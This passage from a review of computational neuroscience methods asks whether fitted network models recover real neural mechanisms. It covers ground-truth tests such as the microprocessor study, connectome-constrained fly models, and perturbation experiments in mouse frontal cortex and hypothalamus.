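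Langdon and Engel's check on the 50-unit network does not remove this worry for cortex, because the network and the circuit had the same form of equation and every unit was visible. The method also worked when they gave the network a smoother response curve, which suggests it can tolerate small mismatches, but real neurons differ from the model in many more ways.

Information about anatomy can help. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which uses a simulated zebrafish, an unconstrained model relied on recurrent connections that the simulated fish did not have. A model given the possible connections between two groups of neurons, but not their strengths, recovered the correct pattern.

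Das and Fiete's remedy was to disturb the network with a simple suppressive input that pushes its activity far from the usual patterns. For a short time afterwards, the correlations reflect the connections more directly. With enough data of this kind, even a basic correlation method could do better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) builds known interventions into the fitted model and gives conditions under which the data determine the model up to an affine change of coordinates (a linear transformation plus a shift).

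## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Qian and colleagues knew that the line attractor in one of their fits was false because they had built the simulated chain of neurons themselves. With a recording from cortex, they would have had no way to tell. This is why it helps to test a method on a system whose mechanism is known, often called the ground truth, before trusting it on a brain. Some AI researchers test their methods on models built to contain a known mechanism. If a method gives wrong answers about a known system, researchers need a good explanation for the errors before they believe its answers about cortex. Right answers are weaker evidence about the method, because the known system may be simpler than a brain or may happen to fit the method's assumptions.

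### A microprocessor as the animal

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and recorded its activity as each game started up.

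In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as brain lesions are often interpreted might conclude that some of the 385 were specialized for Donkey Kong, one of the games.

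The chip repeats a short cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, including registers, which each hold one byte, and a unit that does arithmetic. It then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Each game is a different list of instructions, and each transistor does the same simple job in every game, such as helping to add two bits. A transistor can be necessary for just one game merely because the other games' start-up instructions don't happen to depend on it.

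The tuning curves were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much like neurons in visual cortex, but none of the five they show directly helps set the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the chip's activity differed between stages of the game.

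They also tried methods that analyze many transistors together. Averaging the activity within regions of the chip gave rhythms that resembled those of real brains but were only a by-product of the computation. A method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

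The analysis closest to those used on cortex reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but finding them reveals very little about how it processes information. Similarly, a regression that finds a choice axis or a motion axis in cortex can show that a population carries that variable without showing what the circuit does with it.

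Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He notes that brains respond variably to the same situation, rewire themselves as they learn, and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. He also says that the brain's software is its hardware, whereas a chip's software is separate. Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip.

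Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips are very different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment the researcher can think of. This answers the objection about variability well, but it is less convincing about software, because a game is stored in memory and no transistor could have been specialised for it. Months of training can change a monkey's cortex to suit a task, so asking which neurons serve that task is more reasonable than asking which transistors serve Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

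The result also depends on what counts as understanding. The study compares each analysis with what an engineering student would know about the chip and judges that it falls well short, but does not quantify the gap. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) uses the study to ask whether examining the processor is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour. The study shows most convincingly that familiar-looking results can come from a system in which they mean very little. It is weaker evidence about the methods used in the work on context and movement, which start from a defined task and fit explicit dynamics. Testing those methods requires a known system that performs such tasks.

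### Trained networks as stand-ins for circuits

Versteeg and colleagues use task-trained networks as test systems. Modellers had often tested their methods on systems such as the Lorenz equations, which have complicated dynamics but perform no task and receive little or no input. A trained network performs a task and receives input, and researchers can inspect its fixed points and inputs directly.

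To create a test dataset, the toolkit trains a network on a task, takes the activity of some of its units as the firing rates of simulated neurons, and generates random spikes at those rates. A data-driven model receives only the spikes and, sometimes, the true inputs. The researcher then compares the model's rates, hidden states and inputs with those of the trained network. The five tasks include the three-bit memory, a set of 15 cognitive tasks and the control of a simulated arm with six muscles.

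A fitted model can go wrong in three ways. The most familiar is underfitting, where the model is too simple, too heavily penalised or too briefly trained to reproduce the activity. A linear dynamical system fitted to the three-bit memory underfits however long it trains, because no linear system can have eight separate stable points. Underfitting is fairly easy to notice because the model predicts neural activity badly.

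A fitted model can also have features that the real system lacks. Suppose the real system's state is a single number, *z*, and the model's hidden state has two, *z* and *w*. If the predicted firing rates depend only on *z*, they can be perfect whatever *w* does. A researcher who plots the hidden state will still see a second dimension, perhaps with its own fixed points, and may mistake it for part of the mechanism.

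The toolkit detects this with a measure called State R². Let **z** be the true state and **ẑ** the model's. The measure finds the best fit of the form

$$\hat{\mathbf z}\approx A\mathbf z+\mathbf b$$

and reports how much of the variance in the model's state it explains. If *w* is unrelated to *z* and accounts for a fifth of the variance in the model's state, State R² is 0.8, even though the firing rates are perfect. As with Qian and Pehlevan's penalty, the direction of the prediction matters, because the model's state contains *z* and would predict it perfectly.

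The third failure, which Versteeg and colleagues call dynamical misattribution, occurs when the inputs are unknown and the model has to infer them. It may then credit the inputs with activity that the circuit produces itself, or the reverse, since a suitable input can offset any change in the dynamics. In the one-unit memory described at the start, the term tanh(2*r* + *u*) lets the unit hold its last value. Now take a unit with no self-excitation,

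$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt}=-r+v$$

and let the inferred input *v* equal that term at every moment of the recorded path. The two units then follow exactly the same path, but the second one has no memory, since its activity would decay to zero without *v*. A modeller would conclude that this area receives a remembered value from elsewhere, when in fact it does the remembering.

### What the scores missed

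Versteeg and colleagues tested how a model's size affects its errors by fitting 35 models to the three-bit memory, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 hidden dimensions. They gave all the models the true inputs. The models with two dimensions underfitted. State R² fell steadily as the number of dimensions grew, because the models were adding features that the network did not have. Models with between 8 and 16 dimensions best matched the network's stability, measured by how quickly nearby paths separate or converge.

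State R² cannot be computed for a real brain, because nobody knows the true state. The toolkit therefore also includes cycle consistency, which measures how much of a model's hidden state can be recovered from the firing rates it predicts. In the example with *z* and *w*, the rates contain nothing about *w*, so this score is also 0.8. Across the 35 models, cycle consistency closely followed State R². Likewise, a model's success at predicting the spikes of neurons withheld from it closely followed its accuracy on the true rates. On this task, researchers with only recordings could therefore have detected both underfitting and invented features. Cycle consistency can still miss an invented feature that has a very small effect on the predicted rates.

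Another task shows that choosing the model that best reproduces the activity can mislead a modeller. The network has to remember which of two cues it received, and it does so through the timing of an oscillation. Its output comes half a cycle later, relative to a reference rhythm, after one cue than after the other. The team simulated 600 neurons from this network, each firing about twice a second, as in recordings from the hippocampus. As they fitted larger models, the share of variance explained in the true firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

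The hidden states of the fitted models separated the two cues as if the network had stored them in different levels of activity, when it had stored them in the timing of the oscillation. The model with the best predictions was among the most misleading. Even the State R² of 0.92 could have misled a researcher, because, as with CKA, a score can be high despite an error in the small component on which the interpretation depends.

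The team then treated the inputs as unknown and fitted the three-bit memory with LFADS, a widely used method in which one part of the model infers the inputs and another generates the dynamics. A penalty pushes the inferred inputs toward an assumed pattern of mostly small values with occasional large ones. With a weak penalty, the inferred inputs looked like the network's state instead of the brief pulses it had received, as in the one-unit example. With a stronger penalty they resembled the true pulses, until the penalty became so strong that the model underfitted.

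Models with accurate and inaccurate inputs could produce almost identical activity, and many models with very inaccurate inputs scored well on both measures that need no ground truth. Only the models with accurate inputs had the right arrangement of fixed points. One model with inaccurate inputs had no fixed points at any of the eight memories. A model can therefore reconstruct activity almost perfectly and have a simple hidden state even though its dynamics are entirely wrong.

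Supplying the true inputs does not always solve the problem. In the arm task, a model receives the muscles' lengths and velocities and the hand's position at every moment. Much of the structure in the network's activity was already in those inputs, so even the linear system that failed on the three-bit memory appeared to capture that activity. Kalidindi and colleagues raised the same difficulty about rotations in motor cortex, but here the network's own dynamics are available for comparison.

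These tests are more useful for finding bad methods than for certifying good ones. The simulated neurons' firing rates depend on the network's state in a simple way that the main measures also assume, and the fits with unknown inputs were given the number of inputs. Versteeg and colleagues warn that the penalty that worked here is unlikely to work for data with different properties. No existing measure of input accuracy works without the true inputs, and they expect that developing one will require perturbations and recordings from several brain areas.

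### Recovering the state but not the law

The toolkit's main scores compare paths and firing rates, so they test the dynamics only indirectly. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, made the direct comparison for a single neuron. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre with three hidden variables, called gates, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate *x* moves towards a target that depends on the voltage V:

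$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x_\infty(V)-x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

The gate called *m* opens the sodium current and has a short time constant τ, so it follows its target closely.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 runs of this neuron and trained models to predict the next 20 milliseconds from the previous 15. The models received only current and voltage, with no information about what the gates were or how many there were. In some runs, the researchers controlled the current and recorded the voltage. In others, called voltage clamp, they held the voltage at chosen values and recorded the current.

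After training, the team fitted a map from each model's hidden state and the voltage to the true gating variables. Under voltage clamp, the map recovered *m* with an R² above 0.99. Without further tests, the team could have announced that machine learning had rediscovered a hidden variable of the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

The team then used the same map to convert each model's dynamics into a rate of change for *m*, and compared it with the true rate at the same moments. The models represented *m* accurately but had the wrong law for how it changes, with an R² of only 0.27, 0.30 and 0.11 for models with three, five and six hidden dimensions.

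The difference is less surprising given that *m* follows the voltage so closely that the voltage alone predicted it with an R² of 0.976. A model could therefore score well without representing much about the gate itself. The equation also makes small errors in a fast gate matter more. If the estimated gate is off by *e*, the true law evaluated at that estimate gives a rate that is off by −*e*/τ. When *e* is 0.01, the error in the rate is 0.002 per millisecond with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but 0.1 per millisecond with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds. The model's own departure from the law adds to this error or partly cancels it, so two models that recover the gate equally well can have very different errors in their dynamics.

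Zang and colleagues checked whether the conversion itself ruins the comparison. They rewrote the true equations in two other sets of coordinates, one linearly related to the gates and one not, and put them through the same procedure. The R² for the rate of change was 0.995 and 0.970 respectively, so the test can give a high score when the underlying law is correct. The gap also appeared in other kinds of model. The best predictor among them recovered *m* with an R² of 0.993 but its rate of change with an R² of only 0.41.

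An experiment on interventions shows why the law matters. It compared equation-discovering models that were given information about what the experimenter was controlling with models that were not. Both recovered the gates about equally well on new kinds of stimulus, with an R² near 0.74. But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the score for the rate of change was 0.63 for the models with that information and −0.12 for those without it, worse than always guessing the average.

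The study used one simulated neuron with fixed parameters, and Zang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and maps they tested. But their test is stricter than most tests of cortex models. If a decoder can read the accumulated evidence from a fitted model, the model has recovered part of the state, but it may not add up evidence the way cortex does.

### Starting from the wiring of a fly

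Training determines the connections in all these models, which is one reason they can produce the right activity through the wrong mechanism. In a few small brains, researchers have mapped the actual connections with electron microscopes, producing a wiring diagram called a connectome. A modeller can take the connections from this diagram and train only what it leaves out.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the circuits with which a fruit fly detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

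$$w_{ij}=\sigma\,\alpha\,N_{ij}$$

where N_ij is the number of synapses counted under the microscope and σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, taken from measurements of the cells' chemistry. The strength of a single synapse, α, is unknown, but the model assumes that it is the same for every connection between the same two cell types. All neurons of one type also share a time constant and a resting voltage. This leaves only 734 numbers to train.

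The team trained these numbers on film clips, from which the model had to estimate the motion at each point of the image. A small extra network produced the estimate from the neurons' activity at a single moment. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, which the extra network could not do, so the fly circuit had to.

The training used no recordings of neural activity, so the team could compare the model's neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 copies and focused on the ten that performed the task best. Some cells in the fly respond more strongly when light brightens, and others when it dims. The typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions, and that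 the cells feeding into them do not.

These predictions are about identified cell types, so they are far more specific than a similarity between two paths in state space. However, not all of them are evidence that training helped. A version with the true wiring but random values for the other parameters also predicted well whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, so that success comes from the wiring and the signs of the connections. The random version predicted direction selectivity poorly, and models trained on the task with only a rough diagram of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly. The model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task to predict responses to motion.

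As with grid cells, the researchers knew the main answers before they built the model, but they had much less room to adjust it towards those answers because anatomy fixed most of it. The model also made mistakes. For example, it predicted that a cell type called Tm4 becomes more active in response to a flash of light, when the real cell becomes less active. It also suggests that five further cell types may respond to motion, which experimenters can check.

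### When one wiring diagram allows several mechanisms

The 50 copies fell into three groups in how they modelled T4c, a cell type that responds to upward motion in real flies. The cell preferred upward motion in one group and downward motion in another, and it had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the direction reversed, so performance is a fairly weak guide to mechanism here, even with the wiring fixed.

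The two direction-selective groups differed in how Mi4 and Mi9, two inhibitory inputs to T4, responded to brighter and dimmer light. In the group that got T4c right, these cells had the preferences measured in flies, while in the other group both were reversed. One recording from T4c would therefore have been enough to rule out the wrong group and predict how Mi4 and Mi9 behave.

The freedom that remains comes from what the microscope can't see. The one-unit memory again gives a simple case. Suppose its neuron responds less steeply, which multiplies the drive 2*r* inside tanh by 0.4. With no input, the equation becomes

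$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt}=-r+\tanh(0.8\,r)$$

and its only resting point is zero. An identical wiring diagram describes a neuron that remembers and a neuron that forgets.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how many solutions remain when the wiring is known but the properties of single neurons are not. They used two networks with identical connections. The teacher network stands for the brain, and the student network starts with different neuronal properties and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the wiring is often not enough to determine the dynamics, even when the network must also perform a particular task. Training the student on recordings from some of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity, so that the student's other neurons also match the teacher's. Beiran explains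 this approach in a talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*.

A few recordings can help this much because the neurons influence one another through known connections. If the student has the wrong properties for an unrecorded neuron, the error spreads to the neurons it drives, some of which may be recorded. Without the wiring, fitting could correct the activity of the recorded neurons by adding a connection that doesn't exist, much as the fits to partly observed chains produced a false self-exciting loop. With the wiring fixed, fitting has to change the properties of the neuron that caused the error, or reach some other combination of properties that also matches the recordings. The test is still favourable, because the student has the same form of equation as the teacher and an accurate wiring diagram.

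The fly model's success is consistent with this theory, because its neurons share their properties within each type, which removes most of the freedom that the wiring would otherwise leave. Lappalainen and colleagues also argue that sparse connections help, because a circuit with fewer connections has fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the first one's pattern of connections, but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The typical correlation between the responses of matching units was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. Even noisy information about the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. But these networks lacked the feedback connections that make the one-unit memory so sensitive to a neuron's properties.

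### A simulated fish with nothing hidden

In the fly, researchers can check a model's responses but not most of its inner workings. They can check both in the simulated zebrafish of *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, because they know every connection in the circuit the fish uses to follow moving stripes by turning or swimming. The task was to find a model that predicts the activity of 36 units. An AI language model wrote candidate models as computer programs, and a search procedure repeatedly improved those with the lowest prediction error.

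When the search could use any connections, its best model outperformed standard forecasting methods almost tenfold on new data from the kinds of stripes used in training, but it did much worse on a pattern of motion absent from training. The model had learned regularities of the training stimuli, and the false recurrent connections mentioned earlier served as a memory in place of signals from an earlier stage.

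The researchers then ran a second search in which they supplied the wiring but not the strengths or signs of the connections. The resulting model performed much better on the new motion. Its error in estimating how units influence one another was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's, and its error in predicting how activity settles after a disturbance was more than five times smaller.

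Some of this improvement came directly from the hints. They stated that the units in one group do not connect to one another, which ruled out the unconstrained model's false connections, and they described how the circuit is organised in stages. The signs and relative strengths of the connections are more impressive because the model had to infer them from activity.

The study also gives a reason not to rank models by prediction error alone. The researchers took the true circuit, removed its sensory input, and used it to predict future activity from past activity. It did worse than a simple rule that predicts the recent average and includes no mechanism. Without input, the circuit's activity dies away, while in the fish the moving stripes keep it going. Ranking models by their prediction error on recordings that lack the sensory input would therefore have favoured the simple rule over the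 correct mechanism.

### How far this reaches into cortex

Very little testing of this kind is yet possible in mammalian cortex. The most advanced dataset, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, combines a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of tissue with recordings of how its neurons responded to visual stimuli. Researchers have matched the wiring to the activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. But this volume contains only a small part of the circuit, and its neurons get much of their input from outside it.

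Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used these data to build recurrent networks. They set the starting weights from correlations in the recorded activity and used the neurons' positions and wiring to penalise some connections during training. These networks learned three decision tasks better than ordinary ones. But shuffling which neuron received which starting weights made no significant difference, so the benefit did not depend on reproducing the actual circuit. They judged the networks by their accuracy and the organisation of their connections, and did not test whether the networks predict the activity of the mouse's neurons. The results are evidence that cortical data can help networks learn, which is a different claim from the one tested in the fly.

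Even with a complete wiring diagram of a cortical area, modellers would still have to assume a lot. The review *Connectomes* notes that they have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from its predicted neurotransmitter, and its strength from the number of synapses, although strength is probably not simply proportional to that number. The diagram also leaves out chemicals that change how a whole circuit behaves from one moment to the next. The fly model succeeded in a circuit with regular, repeating columns of well-studied cell types, which made it reasonable to share parameters. It is not clear that parameters could be shared in the same way in frontal cortex, where neurons have mixed responses to stimulus, rule and choice.

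In the disputes about context, nobody mapped the wiring of the monkeys recorded for the 2013 study or of the rats that Pagan and colleagues trained. A wiring diagram from another animal might rule out some circuits, but it would not show how steeply neurons respond, and selection vector modulation and input modulation can differ in that as well as in how neurons connect.

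## Perturbing the brain to test a model's prediction

An experimenter can disturb a circuit to see how it settles afterward, which neither a wiring diagram nor an ordinary recording shows. Mechanisms that look alike in undisturbed activity often predict different responses to a disturbance.

### What a push reveals

A circuit with linear dynamics A and a rival model with different dynamics, A′, can follow exactly the same path if their unmeasured inputs differ in the right way. Now suppose an experimenter adds a small, known push **p** on some trials. If the input is the same with and without the push, subtracting one path from the other removes it. The differences that remain at successive steps are

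$$\mathbf p,\ A\mathbf p,\ A^2\mathbf p,\ \dots \ \text{ in the circuit} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf p,\ A'\mathbf p,\ A'^2\mathbf p,\ \dots \ \text{ in the rival.}$$

An input chosen to reproduce the undisturbed path cannot hide this difference as well.

The one-unit memory is a simpler example. When it rests at −0.96, recordings of it are identical to those of a unit that has no memory and receives a constant input of −0.96 from elsewhere. But if a push moves both units to +0.2, the memory unit continues to +0.96, while the other returns to −0.96.

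The comparison assumes that perturbing the area does not change its input. If the area exchanges signals with another area, the perturbation tests the whole loop, and the experimenter needs further evidence to locate the mechanism within it.

Many perturbations are much less informative than this. *Anterior lateral motor cortex enables contextual decision-making* (2026) used light to suppress the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a frontal area that mice use to plan and make licking movements. Performance fell sharply when ALM was suppressed while the mice had to keep a context in memory. So mice need ALM for the task, but almost any proposed mechanism that places the memory there would predict the same drop.

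A strong test needs a rival mechanism that predicts a different result. Stating the prediction before the experiment also helps, because a modeller who already knows the result can usually find a network that reproduces it. The perturbation should keep activity near its natural levels, since driving neurons to their limits or silencing them may produce responses that have little to do with the task.

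### Two end points in frontal cortex

Many perturbation experiments have targeted the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) in mice. In the usual task, a mouse receives a cue, waits for about a second and then licks to the left or right. Activity during the delay differs according to the coming lick. Either two stable points or a line attractor could maintain this difference. If the network has a line attractor, a push of any size along the line should leave a lasting shift in activity. If it has two stable points, the effect of a small push should fade, while a large push should move the activity all the way to the state for the other choice.

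In 2019, Inagaki and colleagues reported evidence for two stable points in ALM activity. During the delay, the activity moved towards a separate end point for each direction of movement. The researchers briefly disturbed this activity with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The activity usually recovered and reached the same end point. Occasionally it switched to the other, and the mouse then made the wrong movement. The prediction follows from attractor theory, so it does not depend on a network trained for the task.

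The recoveries alone would be weaker evidence, because a copy of the memory in another area could also restore the activity, as in the unit with a constant input. Such a copy explains the switches less well, unless the disturbance sometimes altered the copy too.

In *Attractor dynamics gate cortical information flow during decision making*, Finkelstein, Fontolan and colleagues (2021) trained mice to report stimulation of the somatosensory cortex after a delay, and perturbed the decision with distracting sensory stimuli during the delay. Distractors presented later in the delay had less effect on the choice, although the activity they evoked spread through cortex without weakening. Over the delay, the choice-related activity in frontal cortex became harder to shift.

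The one-unit memory behaves this way as it settles. A push of 0.5 when the activity is at −0.3 moves it across the boundary at zero, and the memory flips. The same push at −0.9 moves it only to −0.4, and the activity then returns. A news release from Janelia, where the study was done, describes the boundary as a barrier that a strong enough signal could still overcome.

The researchers trained networks to reproduce the frontal activity and then analysed them, so the networks explained the recordings but did not predict them. The result also bears on the dispute over context, because it shows that a signal can reach frontal cortex at full strength and have little effect on a decision. But the mice were resisting distractors after they had begun to commit to a choice, while the monkeys in the 2013 study had to ignore irrelevant evidence while they were still deciding.

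### Pushing along a line

Vinograd and colleagues tested the other kind of attractor, in the hypothalamus. They recorded neurons there while a mouse with its head held still watched other mice fight, and fitted a model to the activity. The model had a slow dimension, which formed an approximate line attractor, and a fast one. It therefore predicted that repeated pulses of input along the slow dimension would add up, while those along the fast one would fade.

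The team then removed the other mice and stimulated five neurons at a time, chosen because they contributed most to one of the two dimensions. Each pulse lasted two seconds, with 20 seconds between pulses. In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension rose with successive pulses and stayed above its starting level between them, although it stopped rising after the third pulse. In seven mice, activity along the fast dimension returned to its starting level after each pulse.

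In a further experiment, the experimenters first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off the line. The activity returned to its new position on the line, not its original one. A single resting point with slow decay would not produce this result.

This test comes close to the ideal. The researchers fitted the model before the stimulation, and the stimulated neurons were about as active as they had been during the fights. There was no fight to watch, so a slowly rising sensory input could not have caused the accumulation. Persistence within single cells could not explain all of it either, because unstimulated slow-dimension neurons more than 50 micrometres from the targets also accumulated the pulses.

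The stimulation did not visibly change the mouse's behaviour, so the experiment is evidence about the dynamics but not about their function. It shows that a line attractor found by fitting a model to recordings can be real, which Qian and colleagues' simulations had put in doubt. But these recordings came from the hypothalamus, so the experiment does not confirm the line attractor proposed for monkey prefrontal cortex.

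### Small signals with large effects

Researchers usually analyse the directions of activity that best separate the task variables or capture the most variance. Perturbations in ALM suggest that these directions can miss the activity that matters most for the choice.

Daie, Fontolan and colleagues (2023), in *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding*, used recordings from ALM to estimate how much a unit of activity in each direction influences the mouse's choice. The choice signal grew as it passed through a sequence of directions. The early directions carried little information about the choice but had a large estimated influence on it, while the reverse was true of the late directions. A neuron's selectivity was therefore a poor guide to its influence, and many neurons that favoured one choice were predicted to push the mouse towards the other.

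A chain of three stages shows how this can happen. At each step, the signal passes to the next stage and grows tenfold. A cue that puts 0.01 on stage A produces 0.1 on stage B and then 1 on stage C, whose final sign determines the choice. Stage C accounts for 99% of the total squared activity, yet subtracting 0.02 from stage A at the start changes the final value from 1 to −1 and reverses the choice. Subtracting 0.02 from stage C doesn't change the choice. If this is done at the start, the disturbance is gone by the end, and if it is done at the end, the final value only falls to 0.98.

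The team compared its estimates with an experiment in which light stimulated small groups of neurons in mice. Activity along the early directions set off activity along the later ones in sequence and biased the mice's choices as predicted. This is direct evidence from living brains that the amplification exists. The stimulation data were published in 2021, so the experiment was designed before the prediction was made, but the estimates of influence came from separate recordings. The predictions matched an older theory of feedforward amplification and did not come from a task-trained network.

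### A network fitted to 7,884 neurons

Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, fitted recurrent networks to ALM to find out how the informative and influential directions interact. The data were the average activity of 7,884 neurons on correct left and right trials, with separate networks for the two hemispheres. Each unit stood for one recorded neuron, and the connections had the form

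$$J = UAU^{\mathsf T}$$

where the columns of U are directions in state space, at right angles to one another, and A sets how activity along one affects the others. Three of the columns were coding directions, which separate left from right trials during the cue, the delay and the response. In the recordings, these three explain about 20% of the variance. The fit was free to choose the remaining columns, called residual directions.

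A network with three directions could explain almost 90% of the variance, but only if they were rotated about 80 degrees away from the task axes in the data. Adding nine residual directions brought the coding directions much closer to those axes but raised the explained variance only to 97%, so a modeller who looked at variance alone might well have stopped at three.

The team then pushed a ten-dimensional version of the network for 100 milliseconds at various times in the delay. Early in the delay, pushes along the choice direction died away, but pushes along a few of the residual directions, each accounting for only 1% to 4% of the variance, grew and switched the network to the other choice. The network became sensitive to pushes along the choice direction only later in the delay.

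Experimenters stimulate neurons rather than directions, so the team also selected the neurons most aligned with each kind of direction. Disturbing 20 to 30 of the neurons aligned with an influential residual direction abolished the difference between left and right. These neurons fired at about 4 spikes per second during the delay, and their rates differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials. The neurons most aligned with the choice fired at 14 spikes per second, and their rates differed by 15 between trial types, but the network recovered after the team disturbed them. An experimenter who chose targets by how strongly they encode the choice would have picked the less influential neurons.

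When the researchers withheld the go cue, the network settled into one of two stable states. One circuit can therefore have both amplification early in the delay and attractors at its end, which would reconcile the photostimulation results with those of 2019. The recordings are consistent with this in one respect, since activity along the choice direction had already levelled off by 1.2 seconds on trials when the go cue came 1.8 seconds into the delay instead of the usual 1.2.

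All these pushes took place in the fitted network. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues sometimes describe the result as a change in "behavioral choices", but they measured whether the network's activity ended near the usual end point for the other side. They also fitted the network after the photostimulation results were known. Two average paths put few direct constraints on what happens when activity leaves them, however many neurons they come from. The result was consistent across random seeds, hemispheres and a range of network sizes, though all these networks shared the same assumptions.

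Unrecorded neurons caused Qian and colleagues' fitted models to show spurious self-sustaining activity. This problem is less of a worry here because this network relies heavily on amplification.

The model's more valuable predictions are about experiments that could still prove it wrong. When the team added 1,932 recorded neurons from the motor thalamus, which exchanges signals with ALM, pushing activity along weakly selective thalamic directions disrupted the model's choice, while pushing it along the choice direction mostly did not. If the choice signal depended on selective thalamic neurons exciting matching neurons in cortex, mice should show the opposite result.

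### Why quiet activity might be influential

A circuit that relies on small signals seems fragile, so it is not obvious why a brain would use one. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, show that a preference for low activity is enough to produce it. Their simplest case is a linear network that receives a brief pulse and must output its size after a delay τ. The output at other times is free. Among the networks that do this, they look for the one that minimises

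$$\int_0^\infty |\mathbf x|^2\,dt+\lambda\left(\|W\|_F^2+|\mathbf b|^2\right)$$

where **x** is the activity, averaged over stimuli in the first term, W holds the recurrent weights, **b** holds the input weights, and λ sets how much large weights count against a network compared with high activity.

When λ is large and the delay lasts at least one time constant of the units, the best network holds the value along a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. Ordinary training finds nearly the same solution, which needs only small weights but stays active throughout the delay. When λ is close to zero, the best networks resemble an amplifying chain, which keeps the signal tiny until just before the answer is due. The activity cost of a network with N units cannot fall below τ/N, and a chain can come within a factor of about π of that limit. Longer chains therefore use less activity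 but need larger weights.

The link between quietness and influence follows from a short calculation. Let **q**(t) be the list of influences at time t, so that a small push **p** at that moment changes the final output by **q**(t)·**p**. For a stimulus of size 1, the activity at any moment of the delay must still lead to an output of 1, which means that

$$\mathbf q(t)\cdot\mathbf x(t)=1$$

In the three-stage chain, the products are 0.01 × 100, 0.1 × 10 and 1 × 1. If the activity is small, its influence has to be large. The product of the two lengths is therefore at least 1 at every moment, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

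$$\int_0^\tau|\mathbf x|^2\,dt\ \int_0^\tau|\mathbf q|^2\,dt\ \ge\ \tau^2$$

Noise is a series of small random pushes, so the second integral also measures how much noise reaches the output. If a network uses less activity, more noise must reach its output. In the feedforward linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, by contrast, economical solutions also tend to be robust to noise.

Analysing only the activity of these networks would be misleading. As the weight penalty λ fell, the optimised networks' connections used more dimensions, but their activity still appeared to have only a few because the last stages of amplification accounted for most of the variance. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise, the earlier stages became large enough to see. Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. With a strong weight penalty, they stored the stimulus in separate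 stable points, which disappeared below a critical value of λ.

To compare the theory with ALM, they trained networks to reproduce only the average choice signal recorded from mice, up to just after the go cue. After that point, the signal failed to decay in networks under strong pressure to keep weights small, and decayed too fast in networks under strong pressure to keep activity low. Networks between these extremes predicted the held-out response best. Lowering λ also made residual directions more likely to flip the choice. The networks held their choice through an unexpectedly long delay only if training had included noise.

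The derivation makes the dissociation much less surprising by showing that a simple economy can produce it. It is weaker evidence that economy is why ALM has the dissociation, because Qian and Pehlevan varied two settings and looked for the range that matched known results. They add that neurons may economize on departures from a baseline rather than on activity itself, and that it is unclear how local changes at synapses could build such connections. There are also other candidate explanations. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) argue that neither attractor nor feedforward models can explain how the code in working memory changes over time.

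### Motor cortex in monkeys

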